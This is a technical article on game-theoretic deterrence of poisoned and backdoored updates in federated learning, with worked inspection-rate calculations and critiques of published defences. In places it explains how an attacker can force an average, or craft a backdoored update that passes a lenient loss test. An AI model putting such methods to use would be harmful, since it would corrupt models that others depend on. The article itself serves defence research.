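# Stackelberg games for deterring poisoned updates in distributed training

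## Poisoned updates and leader-follower games

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once, often owned by different people or organisations. Its best-known form is federated learning, which Google introduced so that phones and other devices could improve a shared model while their data stays where it is. It also interests hospitals and banks, which cannot easily pool their records. However, any participant can send updates designed to damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

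One group of defences uses incentives to deter poisoned updates. Whoever runs the training commits in advance to a rule for inspecting contributions and punishing bad ones. A would-be attacker sees the rule and decides whether an attack is still worth making. This is called a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm moves first and its rivals react.

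### One round of training

Distributed training involves a server, which holds the current model, and participants, who train it. In the typical round that Wei and Liu (2024) describe in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, the server picks a small share of the participants and sends them the model. Each participant trains it further on their own data and sends back an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates and starts the next round with the new model.

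Most systems combine updates by taking a weighted average, a method that practitioners call FedAvg. If participant i sends the update Δᵢ, then

new model = old model + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ

where the weights w add up to one and each participant's weight is proportional to the amount of data they hold.

A real update contains one number for every parameter of the model, sometimes billions in all, but a single number is enough to show the weakness of averaging. Suppose ten participants have equal weight and every honest update is 1. If one participant sends −59 instead, the average falls from 1 to (9 − 59)/10 = −5, and the model moves five times as far in the wrong direction. To choose −59, the attacker multiplied the average they wanted by ten and subtracted the sum of the other updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that whenever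 the server adds up updates with fixed non-zero weights, one participant who knows the other updates can force any result. An attacker without that knowledge cannot hit an exact target but can still send an enormous update. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points out that a few bad machines can also do significant harm with moderate values, which are hard to spot.

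### What poisoned updates do

Some poisoned updates, called untargeted attacks, aim to lower the model's quality across the board by stopping it from converging or making it less accurate on everything. Others plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, according to the definition in *FAROS* (2026), but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch of coloured pixels in a photograph. A server that tests the model's accuracy has a decent chance of noticing general damage but is likely to miss a well-made backdoor, because accuracy stays about the same.

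Plain averaging can sometimes withstand poisoning. Some attackers only corrupt their training data and then train on it normally. In label flipping, for instance, the attacker gives every training example a wrong label. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites evidence that averaging can dilute this kind of poison until it has little effect. But dilution has limits. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025) tested label flipping on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Plain averaging still reached 95.3% accuracy when 30% of participants flipped labels, but only 43.5% when 50% did.

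Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that much of the literature overstates the danger because it lets attackers take part far more often than they could in practice. They calculate that if a server draws ten of 100 participants at random each round, an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of controlling at least four of the ten. This correction is fair for networks of phones, but less reassuring for a small consortium in which every member takes part in every round.

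The usual defence is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a few extreme updates can move the result. The trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analysed, drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. In the example above, dropping one value at each end removes the −59 and restores the average to 1. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. With n participants, of whom at most f are bad, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Their guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so with ten participants it covers up to three bad ones. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) show in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that any rule that is robust in their sense needs an honest majority (n > 2f). Of the 14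 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer a robust aggregation rule.

When a robust aggregation rule works, the server ignores the poisoned update, but the attacker faces no penalty and can send another one next round. Deterrence aims to discourage the attack in the first place by making a poisoner's expected loss greater than their expected gain.

### The Stackelberg game

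In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then chooses a best response, the one with the highest expected payoff for the follower. Conitzer (2016) spells out two requirements in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*: the leader cannot go back on the commitment, and the follower sees it before moving. In distributed training, the leader is normally the server, and its strategy is the rule for inspections and penalties. The follower is a participant who can work honestly, send a poisoned update or stay away.

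The leader solves the game from the end. For each strategy x open to the leader, work out the follower's best response y(x). Then pick the x that gives the leader the highest payoff when the follower plays y(x). Game theorists call this backward induction. Conitzer illustrates it with a small game, in which the leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
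|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects Up and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down first, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. A promise to play Down would not be enough, because the follower knows that once it chose Right, the leader would rather play Up and get 3.

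The leader can do even better with a mixed strategy, which commits to probabilities instead of a single action. If the leader commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower still prefers Right, which has an expected payoff of 0.51 against 0.49 for Left. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, and the leader can bring it as close to 2.5 as they like by moving the probabilities closer to even. This depends on the follower seeing the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Random inspection has the same requirement, since participants may know that the server inspects one update in five, but if they also knew which one, they would poison the other four.

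In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. A Stackelberg leader's strategy need not be part of such an equilibrium. The leader who has committed to Down would gain by switching to Up, and a server that has committed to inspections is in much the same position. Once every participant behaves, inspections seem to waste money, so a server that was free to reconsider would cut them back, and participants could again gain by poisoning their updates.

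### When the follower is indifferent

At exactly even odds, the follower in Conitzer's game expects 0.5 from either Left or Right, but the leader expects 0.5 if the follower chooses Left and 2.5 if it chooses Right. The leader's expected payoff therefore depends on how we assume the follower breaks ties. The strong, or optimistic, convention assumes the follower picks the best response that most benefits the leader, while the weak, or pessimistic, convention assumes it picks the one that hurts the leader most.

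Ties matter for deterrence. Suppose that at an inspection rate of 20% a participant expects the same payoff from poisoning as from honest work, and does better by poisoning only when the rate is lower. Inspections cost money, so the cheapest rate that could deter poisoning is 20%, where the tie occurs. Under the optimistic convention the participant stays honest at that rate, while under the pessimistic one they attack.

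Most work on security games (Stackelberg games in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets) uses the optimistic convention. The standard justification, which *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) gives in full, is that the leader can always break the tie by changing its strategy slightly, with little loss to itself. For example, inspecting at a rate of 20.1% makes honesty strictly better. Under the pessimistic convention, an exact optimum may not exist, because any rate above 20% deters, but a slightly lower rate that is still above 20% would always deter with less inspection.

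There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. The first is that the tiny change is not always possible. In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) construct a game in which a single guard must cover four targets in fixed combinations, so the defender cannot adjust the protection of one target alone. The defender's payoff in the optimistic solution is −1/3, but no nearby strategy makes the attacker strictly prefer the target on which that figure depends. The best payoff the defender can induce near the supposed optimum is about −2/3, whereas a quite different strategy would secure close to −1/2. A server that can only inspect participants in fixed batches could conceivably have the same problem.

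The other reason is that real followers make mistakes. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that for almost all payoffs the leader's best commitment under the optimistic convention is either a single action or a mixed strategy at a harmful tie, where the follower has another best response that leaves the leader strictly worse off. Random inspection is a mixed strategy, so a server that computes its optimal inspection rate under this convention should expect that rate to be at such a tie. Changing the rate very slightly restores the guarantee against a participant who calculates perfectly, but it does little against one who slightly misjudges their own payoff or would give up a little to do harm. Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva (2026) plan for the worst response in *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages*, where the followers are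 hijacked drones. A server should do the same and inspect at a rate somewhat above the break-even point.

### Who the follower is

A rational participant does whatever gives them the highest expected payoff. A Byzantine participant may do anything at all, whatever it costs them. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) describes the Byzantine participant as one about whom the designer makes no assumptions, and gives the example of people who pay money, with no reward, merely to sow chaos. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) adds a third type, the altruistic participant, who follows the rules regardless. (Confusingly, Chen and colleagues use "Byzantine attack" as a name for untargeted poisoning. A rational participant could perfectly well carry one out.)

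Krum and the trimmed mean have guarantees against Byzantine participants, provided there are not too many. Deterrence is less general because it assumes rational participants, and a penalty does not deter someone who does not care about losing money. But it might work even when most participants are dishonest, since each one who compares the gain from poisoning with the expected penalty should decide against it.

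Rational participants can still want very different things. A free rider avoids the work of training by sending a fake update. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019), an early paper on the problem, mentions saving computing resources as one motive. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) describes a simple fake update, the difference between the last two models that the server sent out. Free riders who want to use the finished model have a strong reason to keep it good, and *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) notes that their fake updates have little impact on it. A poisoner, by contrast, wants to change the model, and may do all the work that an honest participant does and more.

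A penalty large enough to stop free riding may be far too small to stop poisoning. A free rider gains at most the cost of the work they skipped, which the server can estimate quite well, but a poisoner gains whatever the changed model is worth to them, which the server may have no way to estimate.

Much of the literature nonetheless proves its results for free riders, sometimes under headings that suggest broader results. If saved computation is the only gain in the formula for the cheater's payoff, the theorem covers only free riders. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) are open about this limit in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. They study a party who earns a reward for training a model and might skip some of the steps. They guarantee that such a party cannot profit by saving computation, and they leave irrational attackers who want to corrupt the model to an appendix.

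The paper by Commey and colleagues is easier to misread because its poisoners flip labels with the stated aim of degrading the model, but the payoff in its proof is only the server's payment minus the cost of taking part. With the paper's figures, a payment of 10 and a cost of 2, an honest participant whose update passes the check earns 8 and a poisoner whose update fails it loses 2. The formula gives the poisoner nothing for damaging the model. An attacker with that payoff therefore has no motive to poison, even if the server checks nothing, because honest work costs the same and pays at least as well.

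## When an attack has a negative expected payoff

That formula omits the outside benefit B, which is what a successful attack is worth to the attacker apart from any pay for taking part. For example, a rival company might gain from a worse model, or a fraudster might want a backdoor in a bank's fraud detector. With B included, the server can calculate how often it must inspect, and how much it must take from culprits, to give poisoning a negative expected payoff.

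The calculation needs six other quantities. The values below are only illustrative, and the unit could be dollars or tokens.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Outside benefit of a successful attack | 50 |
| R | Pay for an accepted update | 10 |
| C | Cost of doing the work | 2 |
| P | Penalty for a condemned update, on top of the lost pay | 40 or 340 |
| q | Inspection rate: probability that the server inspects a given update | the server's choice |
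| d | Detection rate: probability that an inspection recognises a poisoned update | 0.8 |
| a | False alarm rate: probability that an inspection condemns an honest update | 0.02 |

In practice d and a depend on the method of inspection, but assume for now that everyone knows them.

### The deterrence condition

The server catches a poisoned update only if it inspects that update and the inspection recognises the poison. The chance of being caught is therefore s = qd. An attacker who escapes collects both B and R. One who does not escape gets neither and pays P. The work costs C in both cases, so the expected payoff from attacking is

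attack = (1 − s)(B + R) − sP − C

An honest participant's only risk is a false alarm, which has probability qa:

honest = (1 − qa)R − qaP − C

A participant who stays out of training has a payoff of zero. A good rule must make the expected payoff negative for attacking and positive for honest work, so that attacking is worse than either alternative.

Attacking is worse than staying away when the attack payoff is below zero, which rearranges to

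s > (B + R − C) / (B + R + P)

The numerator is the attacker's profit if the attack succeeds, and the denominator is the difference between the attacker's payoffs from succeeding and from being caught. With a penalty of 40, the probability of being caught, s, must exceed 58/100 = 0.58 for the attack to have a negative expected payoff. Dividing by the detection rate of 0.8 gives an inspection rate above 0.725. With a penalty of 340, s must exceed only 58/400 = 0.145, which requires an inspection rate above about 0.181.

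That threshold is the right one for an outsider who would join only to attack. Someone who would otherwise work honestly has more to lose, because an attack also puts their ordinary pay at risk. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines deterrence by this second comparison: the expected gain from breaking the rules must be smaller than the gain from keeping them. Here that means

q > B / [d(B + R + P) − a(R + P)]

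The threshold is 50/313 (about 0.160) when the penalty is 340 and 50/79 (about 0.633) when it is 40. False alarms raise the threshold because they reduce the payoff from honesty.

Honest work is better than staying away if R − C > qa(R + P), a condition economists call a participation constraint. When it holds, any rule that makes attacking worse than staying away also makes it worse than honest work, so the server doesn't need to compare attacking with honest work separately.

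The threshold is far lower for a free rider, who saves only the work cost of 2. If inspections recognise fake updates as often as poisoned ones, honest work has a higher expected payoff than free riding once q exceeds C / [(d − a)(R + P)]. With a penalty of 40, that threshold is about 5%, compared with 63% for deterring a poisoner who would otherwise work honestly.

### False alarms and honest participants

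Suppose the server chooses a penalty of 340 and inspects one update in five. An attack then has an expected payoff of −6 and honest work has an expected payoff of 6.6, so the rule deters attacks while keeping honest work profitable on average. However, the server wrongly condemns an honest participant about once in 250 updates, and the loss of 342 wipes out the profit from about 43 accepted updates.

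If the false alarm rate rises from 0.02 to 0.15, the honest payoff falls to −2.5. Attacks still have a negative expected payoff, but so does honest participation, so no one has a reason to stay. If the server then inspects slightly less, at a rate of 0.17, honest participants lose 0.9 per update while attackers gain 3.6, which leaves only attackers with a reason to participate.

The server could raise the pay to R = 13 and inspect updates at a rate of 0.2. Honest participants would then gain 0.4 per update, and attackers would still lose 3.5. It could instead cut the penalty to 40 and inspect three updates in four. Honest participants would then gain 2.4 even with the poor test, and attackers would lose 2. The second option works because inspections deter attacks in two ways: they expose the attacker to the penalty, and they block the attack, which takes away B. The penalty also falls on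 honest participants by mistake, but they have no B to lose, so a server with an unreliable test should rely more on blocking attacks and less on fines.

### What commitment adds

All this assumes the server sticks to its announced rate. To see how much the announcement helps the server, suppose each inspection lowers its payoff by 1 and each undetected poisoned update lowers it by 100. The penalty is 340. The participant chooses between honesty and poisoning at the same time as the server chooses whether to inspect.

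No pair of definite choices is stable. If the participant were sure to be honest, the server would save money by not inspecting, but the participant would then prefer to poison. The server would respond by inspecting, which would make the participant prefer honesty again. In the only equilibrium, both randomise so that each leaves the other indifferent. If the participant poisons with probability x, an inspection saves the server 0.8 × 100x = 80x on average and costs 1, so the server is indifferent at x = 1/80 = 0.0125. It then loses an average of 1.25 per update whether or not it inspects: 100 × 0.0125 without an inspection, or 1 + 20 × 0.0125 with one. The server has to inspect with probability 0.160 to keep the participant indifferent.

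If the server commits first to a rate just above 0.160, honesty is strictly better than attacking for this participant, and the attacks stop. At a rate just above 0.181, attacking is also worse than staying away, and the server loses about 0.18 per update, a seventh of what it lost before.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. The field grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The idea of letting the inspector lead goes back to Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. In his model the inspector can announce a mixed strategy in advance, but the other side has already promised to obey and so cannot openly threaten to cheat. Von Stengel (2014) proves a general version in *Recursive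 Inspection Games*. The committed inspector uses the same inspection probability as in the simultaneous game, but the other side always obeys instead of sometimes cheating. This result uses the optimistic convention for ties, under which an indifferent follower obeys, which is why the example says "just above". The follower's payoff is the same in both games, about 6.9 in the example, so only the server gains from commitment.

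Without commitment, harsher penalties do not reduce attacks. The equilibrium attack probability of 0.0125 depends only on the server's costs, not on the penalty P. Raising P from 40 to 340 would cut the inspection rate from 0.633 to 0.160 but leave the attack rate unchanged. Tsebelis (1989) made this point about speeding drivers and police patrols in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. When a game has only a mixed equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's behaviour. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather. A server commits this fallacy if it raises penalties to reduce attacks but still decides day by day whether to inspect.

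*Commitment versus Flexibility* studies the reverse case, in which the attacker commits first. Earlier writers had dismissed this case on the grounds that nobody can credibly commit to an illegal act. In the example, if a participant could commit to poisoning slightly fewer than one update in 80, inspections would not be worthwhile for the server. The server would stop inspecting, and the participant would earn about 8.6 per update. This does not work against a server that has already committed to its own inspection rate.

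The example leaves out some of the server's costs and income. Wrongly condemning an update harms the model as well as the participant, though at these rates it happens less than once in 270 updates. Penalty income matters more, because if the server keeps the penalties, inspecting an honest update brings in 0.02 × 340 = 6.8 on average and costs only 1. The server would then profit from inspecting every update, and honest participants would need protection from too many inspections. The server could destroy the penalties or give them to someone with no say over inspections, or it could commit to a maximum inspection rate as well as a minimum.

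### A rate or a budget

Von Stengel mainly studies a harder problem, in which the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of rounds and the other side can count them. The game ends if a violation coincides with an inspection. Suppose a server has one inspection for ten rounds, a penalty of 340 and, for simplicity, a perfect test. Compared with honest work, a successful attack gains 50 and a failed one loses 350. By von Stengel's formula, the server should inspect each of the first nine rounds with probability 1/17 and the last with probability 8/17.

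The last round gets so much weight because the participant stays honest only while an inspection is still to come. Once the server has used its inspection, the participant can poison every remaining round, and under this schedule 2.6 rounds remain on average. A server would usually do better to announce an inspection rate than a fixed budget. If it makes a fresh random draw each round and inspects with a probability just above 50/400, or 12.5%, the inspections never run out and the participant stays honest for all ten rounds. This takes 1.25 inspections on average, only a quarter more than the fixed budget, though the server must be able to carry out more if the draws are unlucky.

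Von Stengel showed that if the server does have a fixed budget for checks, its best schedule does not depend on how many violations the attacker plans or has already got away with. This is useful because the server cannot know how many of the updates it skipped were poisoned. The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the attacker would have gained from it.

### Certainty and severity

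The deterrence condition has a close relative in the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else they could do with their time. He wrote the expected utility as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the money value of the punishment, and U the person's utility function. For someone who cares only about average money, substituting s for p, B + R − C for Y and B + R + P for f gives the condition for an attack to be worse than staying away.

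For a risk-neutral offender, only the product pf of the probability of conviction and the fine matters, so halving the probability and doubling the fine leaves the deterrent unchanged. Because catching people costs money and a fine only transfers it, Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such offenders is a probability close to zero combined with an enormous fine. For each of three penalties, the table gives the lowest inspection rate at which the server deters an attack and what honest participants earn at that rate.

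| Penalty | Inspection rate | Honest payoff, a = 0.02 | Honest payoff, a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.725 | 7.28 | 2.56 |
| 340 | 0.181 | 6.73 | −1.52 |
| 3,940 | 0.018 | 6.57 | −2.74 |

Each inspection costs 1, so the second column is also the inspection cost per update. Greater severity saves money, but with diminishing returns. Raising it from 40 to 340 saves about 0.54 per update, and raising it further to 3,940 saves only another 0.16.

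False alarms further weaken the case for harsh penalties with rare inspections. Along the deterrence threshold, lowering the inspection rate by one unit saves the server the cost of one inspection but raises honest participants' expected losses by aB. If the confiscated money benefits nobody, a harsher penalty is a net gain only when an inspection costs more than aB. With the good test, aB is 0.02 × 50 = 1, which equals the cost of an inspection, so the two effects cancel. With the poor test, aB is 7.5, so frequent inspections with mild penalties are clearly better.

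Becker cautioned that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, and the people who run a training network might similarly hesitate to take 3,940 from a participant because of one statistical test. People who enjoy risk are deterred more by a higher probability of punishment than by an equal percentage increase in its severity, and the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. Judges commonly held that certainty matters more, which in Becker's model implies that offenders on balance like risk. *Economics of Criminal Behaviour*, a survey of regression studies, reports that most found that the probability of punishment deters crime, as does its severity to a lesser degree. These findings concern ordinary crime, and people who poison models may differ, but they are still a reason to be wary of very low inspection rates.

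Deterring attacks can cost the server more than it saves. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given what it costs to prevent them. The server spends 0.18 on inspection for every update, including those from people who would never have attacked. If fewer than about one update in 550 would be poisoned without inspections, the expected damage per update is below 0.18 and the server would save money by inspecting nothing. With damage of 100 per attack, few operators would want to take that risk, but it could be worth taking if inspections were more expensive.

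### Making the commitment credible

Announcing inspections and penalties deters nobody if the server can later reconsider, because it will skip inspections once participants seem honest. The inspection is the weak part of the threat, since collecting a penalty from someone already caught costs the server little and may even be profitable.

Game theorists rule out such empty threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan remains their best choice at every point in the game. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, apply this requirement to inspectors whose tests can both raise false alarms and miss violations. In their model, the inspector announces a test procedure before the other side moves and cannot later change it. They note that some international safeguards systems work this way. Their equilibrium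 condition, like the one that gives the threshold of 0.160, is that attacking and honest work have equal expected payoffs, except that they assume a false alarm harms the inspected party less than a justified one. A training network could meet this assumption by letting participants appeal and refunding those it had wrongly penalized.

Reputation can make the server's announcement credible. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, models a single inspector who faces a long succession of short-sighted offenders, and finds that an inspector who looks far enough ahead does as well as one who can commit. Skipping inspections saves money now but leads to more attacks later. In training, this mechanism requires participants to see how often the server has actually inspected, for example through a public log. The announcement is also less credible near the end of a training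 run, when the server has little time left to benefit from its reputation.

Published code can bind the server more tightly. A smart contract is a program that runs as written, without anyone's further consent, on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) uses this to justify a Stackelberg model of decentralised machine learning. The party that collects the results deploys its rule as a smart contract, so it necessarily moves first, and the adversary can read the rule before responding. A contract that also holds the participants' money can impose the penalty automatically.

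Participants must also be able to check the inspection rate. Von Stengel imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel with verifiable odds. The digital equivalent is a random number that nobody can predict when the updates come in but anyone can check afterwards. For instance, the server and the participants could each choose a secret number before the round and publish a cryptographic hash of it, so that nobody can change their number later. Once all the updates are in, they would reveal the numbers and combine them to decide which updates to inspect. If only the server supplied a number, it could search for one that gave it little inspection work.

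Smart contracts have limits as a commitment device. If the server's owners can replace the contract at will, they have committed to very little. A blockchain also can't do the inspecting. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe Ethereum, a leading platform for smart contracts, as less powerful than a standard desktop computer and considerably more expensive. The inspections have to happen off the blockchain, and whoever carries them out might be tempted to skip the work and report no problems.

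### What the condition assumes

The deterrence condition assumes that the server knows d, a and the attacker's payoffs, that participants believe the announced rule, that the server keeps to it, and that the attacker maximises expected value.

The outside benefit, B, is the hardest payoff to estimate. At a penalty of 340 and an inspection rate of 0.2, the rule deters outsiders only if B is below about 57. The server assumed 50, so an attack becomes profitable for an outsider if the true value is about one seventh higher. For participants who would otherwise work honestly, the limit is slightly higher, at 65. If B were really 100, the server would need to inspect 30% of updates. The server can protect against an underestimate by inspecting more than its estimate requires, since each extra percentage point costs only 0.01 per update and slightly raises the risk for honest participants.

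Participants respond to the inspection rate they expect. If the server inspects 20% of updates but an attacker thinks it inspects 10%, the attacker expects a payoff of 26 and goes ahead. A penalty of 340 also has little effect on someone who has only 100 to lose. Deterring that person requires an inspection rate of 45.3%, so the limits on what a server can confiscate matter a great deal. The formula does not describe attackers who care about something besides money or who enjoy the gamble.

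The attacker has some control over the detection rate. A server might test its inspections on typical poisoned updates and measure d = 0.8, while a careful attacker designs an update that the same inspections detect only 60% of the time. At an inspection rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 340, that update has an expected payoff of 10, compared with 6.6 for honest work. Avenhaus and Okada assume that the violator picks the violation hardest to detect, and they choose the test that performs best against it. The d in the deterrence condition should therefore be the detection rate for the best-disguised attack that is still worth B, which is usually lower than the rate for attacks the server has already seen.

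## Inspecting updates by their effect on held-out data

The detection rate d depends on how the server inspects an update. A simple method is to try the update on a copy of the model and see how well the model then performs. For this the server needs some clean data that it has never shared with participants, known as held-out or validation data. The test has four steps:

1. Apply one participant's update to the current model, leaving out everyone else's.
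2. Run the resulting model on the held-out data and compute its loss, a number that rises as the predictions get worse.
3. If the loss is below a threshold, accept the update and pay the participant. Otherwise, discard the update and pay nothing.
4. Average the accepted updates to produce the next model.

The server tests an update by running the model on a small dataset, without any training, so it can often test every update (an inspection rate of q = 1). The test also works without an honest majority, because it doesn't compare participants with each other. *Zeno* (2018), an early method that scores updates by their effect on the loss, needs only one honest participant. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also needs only one, provided the server has a trusted dataset.

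### Paying only for updates that pass

Commey and colleagues built a payment scheme on this test. They model each round as a Bayesian game, in which players have private information. Each participant is either benevolent or malicious, and the server knows what fraction are malicious but not which participants are. Each participant sends either an honest or a poisoned update. The scheme has no fine, so P = 0 in the deterrence condition.

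The paper proves two theorems. The first is that honest participants profit if the reward R exceeds C/(1 − a), where C is their cost and 1 − a is the probability that an honest update passes the test. With a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, honest updates need to pass more than one time in five. The second theorem is about poisoners, whose expected payoff is (1 − d)R − C, where d is the probability that the test catches a poisoned update. This payoff is negative if d is close to 1, which the proof assumes on the grounds that a model trained on wrong labels will do badly on correctly labelled data.

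The server acts as a leader who commits to a rule, because it fixes the reward and the threshold before anyone trains. But Commey and colleagues chose the numbers by hand and did not solve for the server's best rule. With B left out of their formula, the attack has a negative expected payoff once the detection rate d exceeds 80%. With the illustrative B of 50, d must exceed 58/60, or about 96.7%, because a caught attacker loses only their pay and their costs.

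### What the accuracy figures measure

The experiments used 100 participants, each with a different mix of classes, and ran for 40 rounds. The server held 200 validation examples and accepted any update with a loss below 2.5. Attackers relabelled every image as the next class, so a 3 became a 4. FashionMNIST, the second dataset, contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Dataset and share of attackers | Plain averaging | Krum | Loss test with payments |
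|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30% | 95.27% | 85.31% | 96.96% |
| MNIST, 40% | 87.13% | 87.22% | 97.00% |
| MNIST, 50% | 43.52% | 81.56% | 96.72% |
| FashionMNIST, 30% | 80.74% | 73.68% | 81.89% |
| FashionMNIST, 40% | 78.60% | 69.03% | 80.30% |
| FashionMNIST, 50% | 35.44% | 0.33% | 80.67% |

The loss test protected the model from this attack. On MNIST, with half the participants attacking, it beat plain averaging by 53.2 percentage points and Krum by 15.2. The paper's abstract gives the gap over plain averaging as 51.7, which is roughly how far plain averaging fell between 30% and 50% attackers. Krum's 0.33% is far below the 10% expected from random guessing, so Krum had probably been selecting attackers' models, which had learned the shifted labels well. Krum's guarantee covers at most 48 attackers out of 100.

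However, the experiment tested filtering, not deterrence. The simulated attackers poisoned every update whatever it cost them, and the accuracy figures would have been the same if the server had paid nobody. Testing deterrence would require participants who can change their behaviour when the payments change.

The financial figures are also doubtful. For MNIST with 50% attackers, the paper reports an average honest payoff of 7.79, which implies that the test rejected about 2% of honest updates. It also reports that the server spent about 31,200 in total, but 50 honest participants could have earned at most 20,000 over 40 rounds. The reported total matches 7.79 × 100 × 40, as if all 100 participants had been honest.

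### A threshold that guesswork can pass

The threshold of 2.5 is very lenient if the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifying images. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that ignores the image and assigns each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of −ln(0.1) = 2.30 and passes. A model that always assigns the correct digit a probability of 0.09, which is worse than guessing, also passes, with a loss of 2.41.

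The test caught the attack in the experiment because the attack was crude. A model that has learned shifted labels might give the correct digit a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.61. A subtler attacker could send a model that gives the correct digit a probability of 95%, except on 7s, where it gives 0.1%. This model would misread every 7, but its loss would be about 0.74, far below the threshold. A backdoor need not raise the validation loss at all.

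The threshold also rewards free riding. A participant can return the server's own model without training it. This takes almost no computation and passes whenever the current model meets the threshold. Even an untrained network typically starts near 2.30. Free riders therefore earn nearly 10 per round, while honest participants earn at most 8. Under the paper's payoff formula, the best response is to skip training, and if everyone did so, the model would never improve.

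The server could fix much of this by rewarding improvement instead of a fixed level of quality. An unchanged model would then score zero, and guesswork would score below zero once training was under way. This scoring would still need to be tested on harder data than MNIST and against stronger attacks than label flipping. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% relied solely on MNIST, which is so simple that models often withstand attacks on it without any defence. About 40% used simplistic attacks such as label flipping. The paper recommends attacks tailored to the defence, which here would mean updates designed to do as much harm as possible while still passing the acceptance rule.

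### Attackers who choose how much to poison

An attacker can also poison a little instead of a lot. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, model this choice for backdoors. Each attacker picks a poisoning ratio ρ between 0 and 1, the share of their training examples that carry the trigger. The server in this model has a different kind of inspection, which looks for statistically unusual updates and reduces their weight in the average:

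weight ∝ r + θ − λρ

Here r is the participant's reputation from earlier rounds, θ is a constant, and λ is the penalty weight, which sets how sharply the server marks down suspicious updates. The attacker's payoff is the weight times the poisoning ratio. Up to a constant factor, and with a simplification that treats the total of all the weights as fixed, this is

(r + θ)ρ − λρ²

Poisoning more examples strengthens the backdoor but reduces the update's influence. The attacker's payoff is highest when the fraction of examples poisoned is ρ = (r + θ)/(2λ), or 1 if that value exceeds 1. With r = 0.8, θ = 0.4 and λ = 1, for example, the attacker poisons 60% of their examples. Doubling λ halves this to 30%.

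No finite λ brings the ratio to zero. For small amounts of poison, the attacker's gain grows in proportion to ρ while the loss of influence grows only with ρ², so a little poisoning always benefits the attacker. Full deterrence would require a loss that starts as soon as there is any poison, such as forfeited pay, and an inspection that can detect lightly poisoned updates. The formula also implies that participants with better reputations poison more, because the server gives their updates more weight.

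The paper solves a simultaneous game, although it describes the server as anticipating the attacker's best response, as a Stackelberg leader would. The order of moves makes no difference here because the server's payoff never falls as λ rises, whatever the attacker does, so the server picks the highest λ available. It faces no trade-off because its payoff leaves out the harm to honest participants whose updates look unusual. Wehbi and colleagues recognise this harm and deal with it outside the game, by setting the maximum λ to 1 by hand. A Stackelberg version could include the harm in the server's payoff and solve for the best λ.

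Wehbi and colleagues tested the system on images of road signs with 300 participants, of whom the server drew 40 per round. Up to 30% of participants were malicious and set their poisoning ratios by the formula. After 100 rounds, the backdoor worked on 1.1% to 11% of images containing the trigger, compared with 100% under plain averaging and 24% to 76% under two other defences. In a separate test, the success rate ranged from 16% to 45% as the researchers varied the reputation formula, so the result depends on tuning. They measured accuracy and backdoor success, which cannot separate the effect of attackers poisoning less from that of the server filtering better.

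### Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

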